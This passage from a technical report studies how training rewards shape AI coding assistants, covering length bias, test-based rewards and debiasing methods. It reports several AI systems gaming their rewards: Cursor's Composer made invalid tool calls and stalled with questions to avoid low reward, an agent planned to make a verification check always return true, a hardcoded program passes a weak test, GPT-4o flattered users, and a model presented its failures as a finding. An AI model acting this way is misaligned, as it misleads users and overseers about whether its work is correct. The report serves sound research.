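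reward = 1 − | length/L − 1 |

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens, and L was 250 for the technical questions. Language models simulating a panel of human judges then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The table shows how often the panel preferred the trained model's answers. It also includes a method that picks the longest of eight answers, with no further training.

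| Task | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all the benefit of the learned one. On technical questions, picking the longest answer did almost as well. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may favour long answers, and nobody ran any code from the technical answers. The experiment therefore shows that a length reward can produce apparent progress, but not whether the answers became more or less correct.

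Singhal and colleagues also measured how much the learned reward rose among answers of similar length. On web questions, these gains made up only 2% of the total increase, so nearly all of it came from longer answers. On technical questions they made up 53%. This may be partly because technical answers were already close to the length limit, and features other than length may also matter more for them.

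Rewarding comments increases them just as readily. In *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) guided a model's choices while it wrote, without changing its parameters. Their planner completes a partial program in different ways, runs each completed version on public tests, and uses the results to decide which continuation to explore next. Changing the planner's objective also produced heavily commented programs from the same model. A model can therefore write many more comments than it usually does, without further training, if the objective rewards them.

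### Preferences that improved code

Training on human preferences has also improved coding performance, as Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found with their large models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Human ratings therefore don't inevitably make code worse, even when the raters aren't checking programs. One possible reason is that learning to be helpful brings out coding ability that a large model already has.

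*Code-Optimise* (2024) ran a model's own solutions and labelled them by whether they were correct and how fast they ran. Training on these preferences improved correctness and shortened the programs by up to 48%, although length was not one of the labels. Whether preference training lengthens or shortens code therefore depends on which solutions the labels favour.

The Skywork and CodeScaler runs are the strongest evidence that the source of the labels matters more than the use of preferences. Both reward models learned from comparisons, CodeScaler started from Skywork's parameters, and both runs in the final comparison had the same safeguards. Further training on pairs labelled by tests turned a reward that performed much worse than tests into one that slightly outperformed them on the 8B model.

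## Evidence from deployed assistants, and the problem of finding the cause

In a training experiment, researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same. Companies that sell coding assistants often change the training text, the rewards and the instructions together, and they rarely publish what each change did. Outsiders can measure the code an assistant writes much more easily than they can find out why it writes that way.

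### Agents that extend their own code

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured what happens to code when an agent has to keep building on it. They wrote 36 problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text, and later adds support for other languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no tests and no record of its previous reasoning.

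The researchers tracked two kinds of decline in 15 models. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. It doesn't measure how many comments a program has. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass of

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, the count of independent paths that also rose in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass. A program with one 100-line function of complexity 12 and four 16-line functions of complexity 3 would have an erosion of 120/168, or 0.71.

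For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects and to commits sampled from their histories.

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

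The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in verbosity. The researchers based many of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the patterns may miss wasteful habits more common in people. The growth rates are also hard to compare, because the step between two sampled commits may not involve as much work as a checkpoint. The difference in average erosion is more reliable, since neither problem affects it.

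Little of this decline looks like an attempt to please a rater, since a reader would find the code less attractive with every checkpoint. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the model gave each of seven options its own near-identical pair of branches. Duplication rose by 96% and accounted for most of the growth in verbosity, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

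Orlanski and colleagues also gave three GPT models a prompt that listed habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The code still got worse at about the same rate from one checkpoint to the next, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved. The models can therefore write leaner code than they do by default, and training could have set that default. The steady decline is harder to attribute to a preference for verbose code, because it mostly persisted when the prompt told the models to avoid verbosity.

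The leaner code also worked slightly less often. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints with the plain prompt and 9.2% with the new one, a difference of 11 checkpoints. But the plain-prompt figure comes from the model's best run, so some of the difference could be luck.

### Code written in ordinary use

Field studies also find declining quality, using other measures. Kadam summarises a study of GitHub projects before and after they adopted Cursor, with projects that didn't adopt it for comparison. The adopters produced code much faster for a while, but their code complexity and static analysis warnings rose and stayed higher. Liu and colleagues traced warnings to AI-written commits in thousands of repositories and found that many of the problems remained in the latest version. GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, reports a growing share of copied code, but Kadam treats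 such industry figures as weaker evidence.

The evidence on length is mixed. Dou and colleagues, whom Kadam quotes, found that models' solutions to programming exercises were "shorter yet more complicated" than the reference solutions. This is compatible with the SlopCodeBench results, because a short exercise offers few chances to duplicate code. But it means assistants don't always write longer code than people. These field results concern warnings, complexity and duplication, and provide little evidence about comments, the surface feature most often blamed on raters.

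Insecure code is the closest match to code that looks better than it works. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, also summarised by Kadam, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that it was secure. In Kadam's own tests on SusVibes, a benchmark drawn from real repositories, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. A user who runs such code will usually see nothing wrong, like the rater in the theory who is shown a log with the error messages removed.

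Neither result shows that preference training caused the problem. Yao and colleagues made a model's database code far less secure by training the model on tests alone. The participants in Perry and colleagues' study may have trusted the assistant because of its reputation, regardless of how its code looked.

### Verbose code that works

Some programmers describe the opposite problem in recent assistants. On their account, earlier models wrote clear code that often failed, and models trained on tests now write code that works but is tedious to read. For the test-score request at the start of the report, such a model might write:

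```python
def mean_score(scores):
    if scores is None:
        return None
    recorded = []
    for s in scores:
        if s is not None:
            recorded.append(s)
    if len(recorded) == 0:
        return None
    total = sum(recorded)
    count = len(recorded)
    if count > 0:
        return total / count
    return None
```

Unlike answer A, this function handles zeros correctly. It also checks for an empty list twice, so the last line can never run. Either a test-based or a preference-based reward could have produced this code, so we can't identify the cause from the code alone. A reward based only on tests wouldn't penalise the redundant check, and raters might have taken it as a sign of care.

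Such code passes less often when the tests are more thorough. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover what the specification states or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the tests for the new features at 28.1%, and all tests, including those for earlier features, at 14.8%. Across the models, the pass rate on error-handling tests fell from 80.1% at the first checkpoint to 62.2% at the last, so the extra branches didn't reliably make the programs handle errors correctly.

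Reviews by maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would be another check. Orlanski and colleagues cite research in which reviewers routinely removed redundant or unnecessary methods from agents' code. Kadam likewise describes fixes that satisfied an automatic checker but not human reviewers. This supports the first half of the account, since reviewers acted on the excess, but it supports the second half only if the code behaved correctly. Maintainers may also reject a change that passes its tests if it ignores the project's conventions or has a bug the tests missed, so a count of rejected changes is ambiguous unless the maintainers record their reasons.

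Verbosity also hasn't risen steadily as models have become more capable. On SlopCodeBench it fell from 0.50 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.32 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.43 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.48 with Opus 4.7. In Kadam's tests of 13 newer models, the more capable ones generally wrote more maintainable code. The developers' choices probably matter more than capability, but we can't tell from the scores which choices those are.

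### What happened when developers trained on usage

The most direct production evidence that a reward can lead a model to write more comments comes from GitHub Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, an early version of its completion model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote overly long completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and responded by penalising unnecessary commentary.

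This supports the claim that optimisation amplifies a surface feature, in a model meant for a real product, but it doesn't link the comments to mistakes by raters. GitHub doesn't say whether people, another model or a formula scored the completions for quality, relevance and helpfulness, or whether the heavily commented ones failed more often.

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that users accept, but later concluded that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many of the accepted characters stay in the user's code. This measure rewards longer suggestions, and it counts a comment that the user never deletes as much as working code.

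Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how acceptance can serve directly as a reward. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

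0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains reward on average by showing any suggestion with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Suppose users accept 30% of suggestions that look right but contain a subtle error, and 20% of correct ones that look odd. The reward would favour showing the wrong ones, which would average 0.05 each, and hiding the correct ones, which would average −0.05.

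The published results don't show whether this happened. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. This is an improvement for users, but these figures don't measure whether the accepted code worked. Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* reports that training on what developers do improved accuracy on the company's internal completion benchmark about as much as doubling the size of the model.

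Some developers reward appearance deliberately. For Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature similar to Cursor Tab, GitHub uses a large reasoning model to score edits on correctness and on how easy the displayed change is to read. In a trial with users, the November release had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate than the version it replaced, and users hid its suggestions 25.6% less often. Readable edits are easier to check, so this reward may improve users' judgment as well as the edits' appeal.

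Training on longer interactions has led to stranger behaviour. While training Cursor's Composer model, Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the low reward. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed the model was editing less and changed the reward.

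Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because users who need to get work done will complain. Their own trial partly supports this. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But users can complain only about problems they notice. They will soon object if an assistant keeps asking questions, but training could reward a function that silently drops zeros for months before anyone notices.

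### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user ratings distorting a production model involved flattery rather than code. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely cause of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

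The usual checks failed to stop the release. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. This kind of trial measures much the same reactions as the reward did, so it was unlikely to expose errors in them. A trial of a coding assistant that counted only accepted suggestions would have the same weakness.

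The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI suspected that the changes together caused the problem. Code also differs from conversation, because a crash gives the user a reason to withdraw a thumbs-up. That protection is weakest for faults that appear after the user has rated the answer.

### Models that prefer their own work

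Many preference labels now come from LLM judges, which could reinforce a style the models already have. If a judge rates code like its own more highly, and models write more verbosely than people, its labels will tend to favour verbose code.

Better models may not solve this. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability didn't reduce models' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it.

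Tests by the research group Epoch AI suggest what such a judge might overlook. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch's own work met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round, describes a graph by Claude Fable 5.1 that was crammed with information, where an Epoch designer had made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding. Neither example involves code style or a model judging its own work, and models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding. The examples make it plausible that LLM judges prefer verbose code, but Epoch's tests didn't measure this.

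### Other explanations for verbose code

Even if every rater and judge were accurate, an assistant could be verbose for several other reasons, the first being the text it learns from. GitHub trained its completion model partly on pairs of docstrings and functions, which teaches a model to associate the two. Textbook examples and tutorials explain each step for beginners, and a model that imitates them may do the same for an expert.

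Instructions can have a similar effect. A company may tell its assistant to explain its work, and users may ask for careful or well-documented code. Kadam found that when models had a single attempt, general instructions to write high-quality code increased maintainability warnings on every model tested. The prompt that made code leaner on SlopCodeBench listed specific habits to avoid, which may explain the different result. However, agents on SlopCodeBench wrote verbose code even without a request for explanation. The plain prompt asked them only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies.

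Test-based training can also lengthen answers through its arithmetic. Liu and colleagues, whom Kadam cites, found that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used group-based method, artificially increases length, especially for incorrect answers. In its original form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it, so each token is adjusted in proportion to

(answer's score − group average) / length of answer

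The method also divides by the spread of scores in the group, which is the same for every answer and doesn't affect this comparison. Suppose two wrong answers both score 0.5 below the average, one with 200 tokens and the other with 800. Each token of the short answer gets a penalty of 0.0025, and each token of the long one about 0.0006, so training discourages the long wrong answer less per token. Among correct answers, short ones get the larger boost per token. A model that often fails can therefore drift towards long answers even though no rater, judge or test favours length.

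This effect applies to the whole answer, which usually includes reasoning as well as code. Kadam knows of no study that directly measures whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. Cursor noticed that Composer 2 left long chains of reasoning in its comments, which is a possible link between the two.

Finally, users may want the extra text, as the higher ratings for commented code in Figl and colleagues' experiment suggest. If so, preference training has passed on a real preference rather than a rating error.

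Preference training remains a plausible cause alongside these. Singhal and colleagues reproduced most of its apparent benefit with a reward for length alone, and among CodeScaler's highest-scoring programs, the wrong ones tended to be longer. But these experiments show what such training can do, not what made a particular assistant verbose. A deployed assistant has usually been through every stage that could have had this effect, so its verbosity is hard to trace to any one of them.

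### Data that could separate the causes

A developer could learn most from saved copies of one model, taken before and after each stage of training. Each copy would write programs for the same tasks, with the same instructions, and the developer would count comments and redundant lines and run hidden tests. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | When verbosity should appear | Change that should reduce it |
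|---|---|---|
| Training text | Before any reinforcement learning | Leaner examples in the training text |
| Instructions | Only when the instructions are present | Removing the instructions |
| GRPO's length effect | During test-based training, mainly in wrong answers | Dividing by a constant instead of by length |
| Raters' or judges' errors | During preference training | Labels from people or judges who know which programs work |
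| User demand | During preference training | Labels from users who want less explanation |

The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart because both predict more comments after preference training. A developer could separate them by showing the same raters the results of thorough tests and asking them to compare the programs again. Raters who had taken comments as a sign of correctness should change their minds about the faulty programs, while raters who like comments for their own sake should still choose the commented program when both work. Usage data could also help if companies counted retained comments separately from retained code, since users who want comments should keep and update them.

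To find out whether working code suffers, the developer would also have to train two copies of the model that differ only in the preference stage and compare their hidden-test results. Only the companies can do this with commercial models. GitHub could already make a similar comparison, because it trained a completion model before and after adding its penalty for needless comments. If it published hidden-test results for both versions, readers could see whether the excess comments had come with more failures or had only made working completions longer.

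## Remedies as tests of the explanation

A remedy can also test the explanation behind it. If reward models overrate programs for their length or comments, removing the reward for those features should lead to shorter programs with fewer comments. If rewarding those features also came at the expense of correctness, more of the programs should work. Remedies aimed at a single cause are the most informative. Rewarding programs for passing tests would correct mistakes by both hurried raters and biased reward models, so its success can't show which caused the problem.

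### Taking length and style out of the score

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) ran this experiment in reverse by planting a bias. It started with 71,600 preference pairs and added false labels, which favoured bold type over otherwise identical text in about 0.7% of the training pairs and lists in 1.4%. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. A small share of consistently wrong labels can therefore create a strong bias, although these labels were unusually easy to learn from because the two texts differed only in formatting. Filtering out biased pairs weakened the preference but substantially reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

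Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, separated length from quality inside the reward model. Their model gives each answer two scores, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. The sum of the two has to predict the rater's choice, as in ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and an extra loss pushes length into the second score:

length loss = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L correlates perfectly with length and r_Q does not correlate with it. The developer then discards r_L and trains the policy on r_Q.

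On general conversations, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 and a panel of eight students also preferred the resulting assistants to ones that gave responses of similar length but were trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. This suggests that the ordinary reward model had rewarded length that added little. A stronger KL penalty also limited length but lowered the assistants' ratings.

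The correction was less complete than the correlation suggests. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Chen and colleagues report accuracy separately for pairs where raters preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model chose the longer answer about 78% of the time, and ODIN's quality score about 73%. A score can be uncorrelated with length across a whole dataset and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in best-of-n sampling.

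Another approach changes the training pairs. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to change either the length or the content while keeping the other fixed. They changed only the length in about 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won. In 47% of these pairs, this reversed the reward model's choice more than half the time. They then trained reward models on about 412,000 comparisons built from both kinds of rewrite.

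A policy trained on one of the new reward models gave answers about 45% shorter than a policy trained on the original, and it beat a fixed opponent more often (32.6% of the time versus 28.5%). A policy trained on a reimplementation of ODIN gave similarly short answers but won only 11.3% of the time, so removing length from the score doesn't guarantee that the score will reflect quality instead.

The reward models remained weak after training. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, their accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, about what guessing would achieve. Training had removed their bias towards longer answers without teaching them much about why people liked the shorter ones.

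Developers can also correct scores without retraining the reward model. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate the average score of answers of similar length and subtract it from each answer's score. Suppose short answers average 1.0 and long ones 2.0. A short answer scoring 1.4 then beats a long one scoring 2.1, because their corrected scores are 0.4 and 0.1. Across 33 reward models, the best version of the method raised RewardBench scores by 3.1 points on average, although some models' scores fell by about a point. The method assumes that length and true quality are unrelated. If longer programs handled more cases correctly, the correction would also remove some of the score that reflected their better quality.

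Corrections can also go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the current state of the art, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. The oldest model couldn't distinguish the short correct answer from the wrong one, but usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and padding a correct answer made them more likely to score the wrong one higher. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. A reward model for code with this fault might mark down a correct program for being well documented.

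Fein and colleagues correct the bias inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, the model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists over padded answers and over concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which padding moves the representation. They then remove that component:

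h′ = h − (p · h) p

If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), h′ would be (0, 4). The rest of the model is unchanged. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The correction also shows that length was a real bias but a minor cause of wrong choices for these reward models on mathematics problems. When each model chose the best of 64 answers to a problem, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, but raised the share of correct choices only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

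Confident wording had a larger effect. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and the same kind of correction reduced this penalty. If reward models for code share the bias, an agent would lose reward by admitting that it hadn't tested something. Correction failed for two other biases. One was agreement with the user, which the researchers couldn't reduce without also reducing agreement with users who were right. The other was a weak tendency to reward or penalise text that resembled a particular language model's writing.

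Reweighting the training data can address several style biases together. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each preference pair affected a reward model's errors, then reweighted the pairs. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the part of RM-Bench where style favours the wrong answer, while overall accuracy held steady. The new weights made the model worse on a group of safety questions, which the researchers traced to a small class of training pairs. Weights computed for one Gemma 2 model also worked for a smaller and a larger one. This is good evidence that style bias comes largely from identifiable preference data, though the data need not contain human errors.

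These results come mostly from conversation, general knowledge and mathematics. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five features, including length, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, which are features of prose. *BiasReducer* (2026) excludes code from the benchmark it builds from human votes. None of the studies of generated code that Kadam reviewed controlled for length when using a judge's score as a reward.

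Correcting for surface features should be easier in code than in prose. A developer can delete every comment from a program and run it to confirm that its behaviour hasn't changed, whereas rewriting a paragraph always risks changing its meaning. Overall length is harder to correct for, because extra lines may contain error handling that the program needs.

### Helping the rater find faults

If raters overrate programs because they miss the faults, showing them the faults should change their ratings. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model built at OpenAI to point out faults in code. It reads a question and a program, then comments on particular lines.

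To train the critic, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as a reviewer would. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained the critic against it. This is ordinary RLHF, except that the person ranking the critiques usually knows where a bug is.

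On programs with inserted bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the model caught substantially more of the bugs. On programs with natural bugs, they preferred its critiques 63% of the time. The human critics came from the same pool as ChatGPT's raters. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

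Neither set of bugs matches the faults that raters overlook in practice. Each natural bug came from an answer that a rater had already marked down for a clear problem. The inserted bugs were harder to spot, but people had designed them, partly to get past an earlier critic.

McAleese and colleagues also considered why the human reviewers missed so many bugs. They gave most weight to the brevity of the reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The missed bugs support the claim that raters misjudge code, but none of these explanations involves a preference for attractive code. The code's appearance may have made the misjudgments worse, but the experiment didn't vary it.

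The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. Contractors who reviewed an answer alongside a critique reporting a problem substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of answers that had been rated flawless. Part of the difference is due to the critic's selection of answers for the first group rather than its influence on the raters.

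Critics that made more claims found more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist. People working with the critic wrote more complete reviews than people alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone. An imaginary bug could still lead a rater to reject a correct program, and if the critic kept making the same mistake, it could distort what the assistant learned.

McAleese and colleagues thought the ideal test would be to train a coding assistant on the improved ratings, but they judged this too expensive and did not do it. They assumed instead that ratings that accounted for more bugs would produce a better assistant. The study therefore shows that help improves reviews, but not that flawed reviews had been making the assistant worse.

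In much of the later research, critiques go directly to the model that wrote the code instead of to a human rater. Kadam found that techniques driven by human feedback are rare in every area of code quality. Self-criticism without outside evidence can do harm. In one experiment that Kadam cites, researchers asked GPT-4o to keep improving ten secure programs, and critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds.

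Farrag found that current AI reviewers miss very few of the bugs in benchmark programs, so a rater who uses one should overlook far fewer such bugs. But a rater who relies on the reviewer could also inherit its biases, including the sensitivity to a program's supposed author that Shahriar and colleagues measured.

### Rewarding programs that pass tests

Test-based rewards ignore appearance, and CodeScaler's success fits the view that labels from tests lead to better code. But a program can pass its tests without solving the task. If the only test of the score-averaging function expects 85 from `[80, None, 90]`, this program earns full reward:

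```python
def mean_score(scores):
    return 85
```

A reader would spot this at once, but it is harder to notice in a longer program that handles the tested cases and little else. An agent may also tamper with the check itself. In a training run that Kadam cites, an agent planned to make the verification function always return true.

Ordinary test suites miss many errors. When researchers gave the HumanEval exercises 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model was allowed, and the ranking of models changed.

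Generating more candidates doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Suppose that 60% of a model's programs are correct, and that all of these and a fifth of the wrong ones pass the tests. Out of every 100 programs, 68 pass, and 60 of those 68 (88%) are correct. A developer who picks a passing program from a thousand candidates instead of ten still gets a correct one 88% of the time. Training could lower this figure if wrong programs that pass are easier to write than correct ones, because both earn the same reward.

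Tests can also reject working code. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model trained on such tests would lose reward for solving the task in a way the test's author hadn't expected.

Even perfect tests of behaviour would not reward readability. On a set of C# tasks that Kadam cites, correctness and structural quality correlated at only 0.075, so selecting for programs that work would do little to favour well-organised ones.

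### Combining tests with quality scores

Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests*, from October 2026, is the broadest test of ways to improve quality without losing correctness. Besides the review, it re-ran ten techniques on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models. To keep budgets equal, Kadam compared a technique that used four model calls with best-of-four sampling, which discards programs that fail the examples in the prompt and keeps the remaining one with the fewest analyser warnings, weighted by severity.

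The quality results also included measures not used in this selection, such as complexity, security tests and the scores of two LLM judges. Kadam rated 440 of the outputs by hand, and an engineer who didn't know the other scores rated 383 of them.

The table shows results for Gemma 4 31B. Warnings are the maintainability problems an analyser found per thousand lines of code, and the judge scored code from 1 to 5. The new contests, unlike HumanEval+, date from after the models' training ended.

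| Technique | Warnings | Judge's score | HumanEval+ | New contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Instructions to write good code | 24.7 | 4.03 | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 24.6 | 4.21 | 85.0% | 26.2% |
| Separate reviewer | 23.1 | 4.16 | 92.3% | 28.8% |
| Revision to remove analyser warnings | 10.2 | 3.94 | 86.1% | 28.5% |
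| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on tests and warnings | 12.9 | 4.51 | 88.3% | 28.1% |

Every technique except the single attempt was allowed four calls. The model trained by reinforcement learning also used best-of-four sampling, so its figures show what training added beyond selection alone.

Self-criticism and a separate reviewer both improved on a single attempt, but best-of-four sampling did better on warnings and in the judge's scores. Across the four models, Kadam also compared best-of-four with prompting, planning, self-criticism, a reviewer and retrieved examples on measures not used to select the best sample. Best-of-four matched or beat each technique in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. Much of the apparent benefit of AI critiques in such systems may therefore come from using more computation.

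Revising code to remove warnings improved it mainly by the measure that guided the revisions, a clear case of Goodhart's law. The technique removed more than 60% of the warnings on all four models, but the main judge rated its code lower than the code from best-of-four on each of them.

Reinforcement learning had a milder version of the same problem. Its reward combined passing tests with avoiding analyser warnings, and the trained Gemma models produced far fewer warnings than best-of-four sampling alone. But the judge's scores were almost the same, and human ratings differed by 0.07 points, well within the margin of error.

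The combined reward avoided the collapse that Yao and colleagues saw in their smallest model. Kadam didn't train a model on warnings alone, so this study doesn't show how much the tests contributed.

The techniques' effect on correctness is less clear. Gemma 4 31B's HumanEval+ score fell by 7.7 points after reinforcement learning, while the other Gemma model's rose by 3.7, which was within the margin of error. Revising code to remove warnings lowered Gemma 4 31B's score by 9.9 points, even though the system kept a revision only if it still passed the examples in the prompt. A few examples are probably not enough to protect correctness when the model is revising for something else.

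However, no technique changed any model's results on the new contests by more than the margin of error. Kadam suggests that the HumanEval+ losses may have occurred because the models had already seen the exercises, or because their scores were so close to the maximum that almost any change would lower them. The contests could have missed losses smaller than about six points.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks in real repositories, revising code to remove warnings lowered Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 75.2% to 66.2%, a drop larger than the margin of error. Improving quality scores can therefore make code less likely to work, but the effect depends on the model and the task.

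Kadam also tested 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 did better than a single attempt on the quality they were designed to improve. Only one beat best-of-n sampling by more than the margin of error, which is about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse than best-of-n. Faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain these results, because 48 of the 52 techniques that Kadam could check came within 5% of a published result.

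Quality scores also need checking against people's opinions. In Kadam's study, the main judge's scores correlated at 0.79 with Kadam's own ratings, after a correction for length. On another benchmark that Kadam cites, LLM judges' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. In another study, judges preferred longer explanations of code where developers preferred shorter ones. Adding such a judge to a test-based reward could bring back the bias towards length, even if no human rater shared it.
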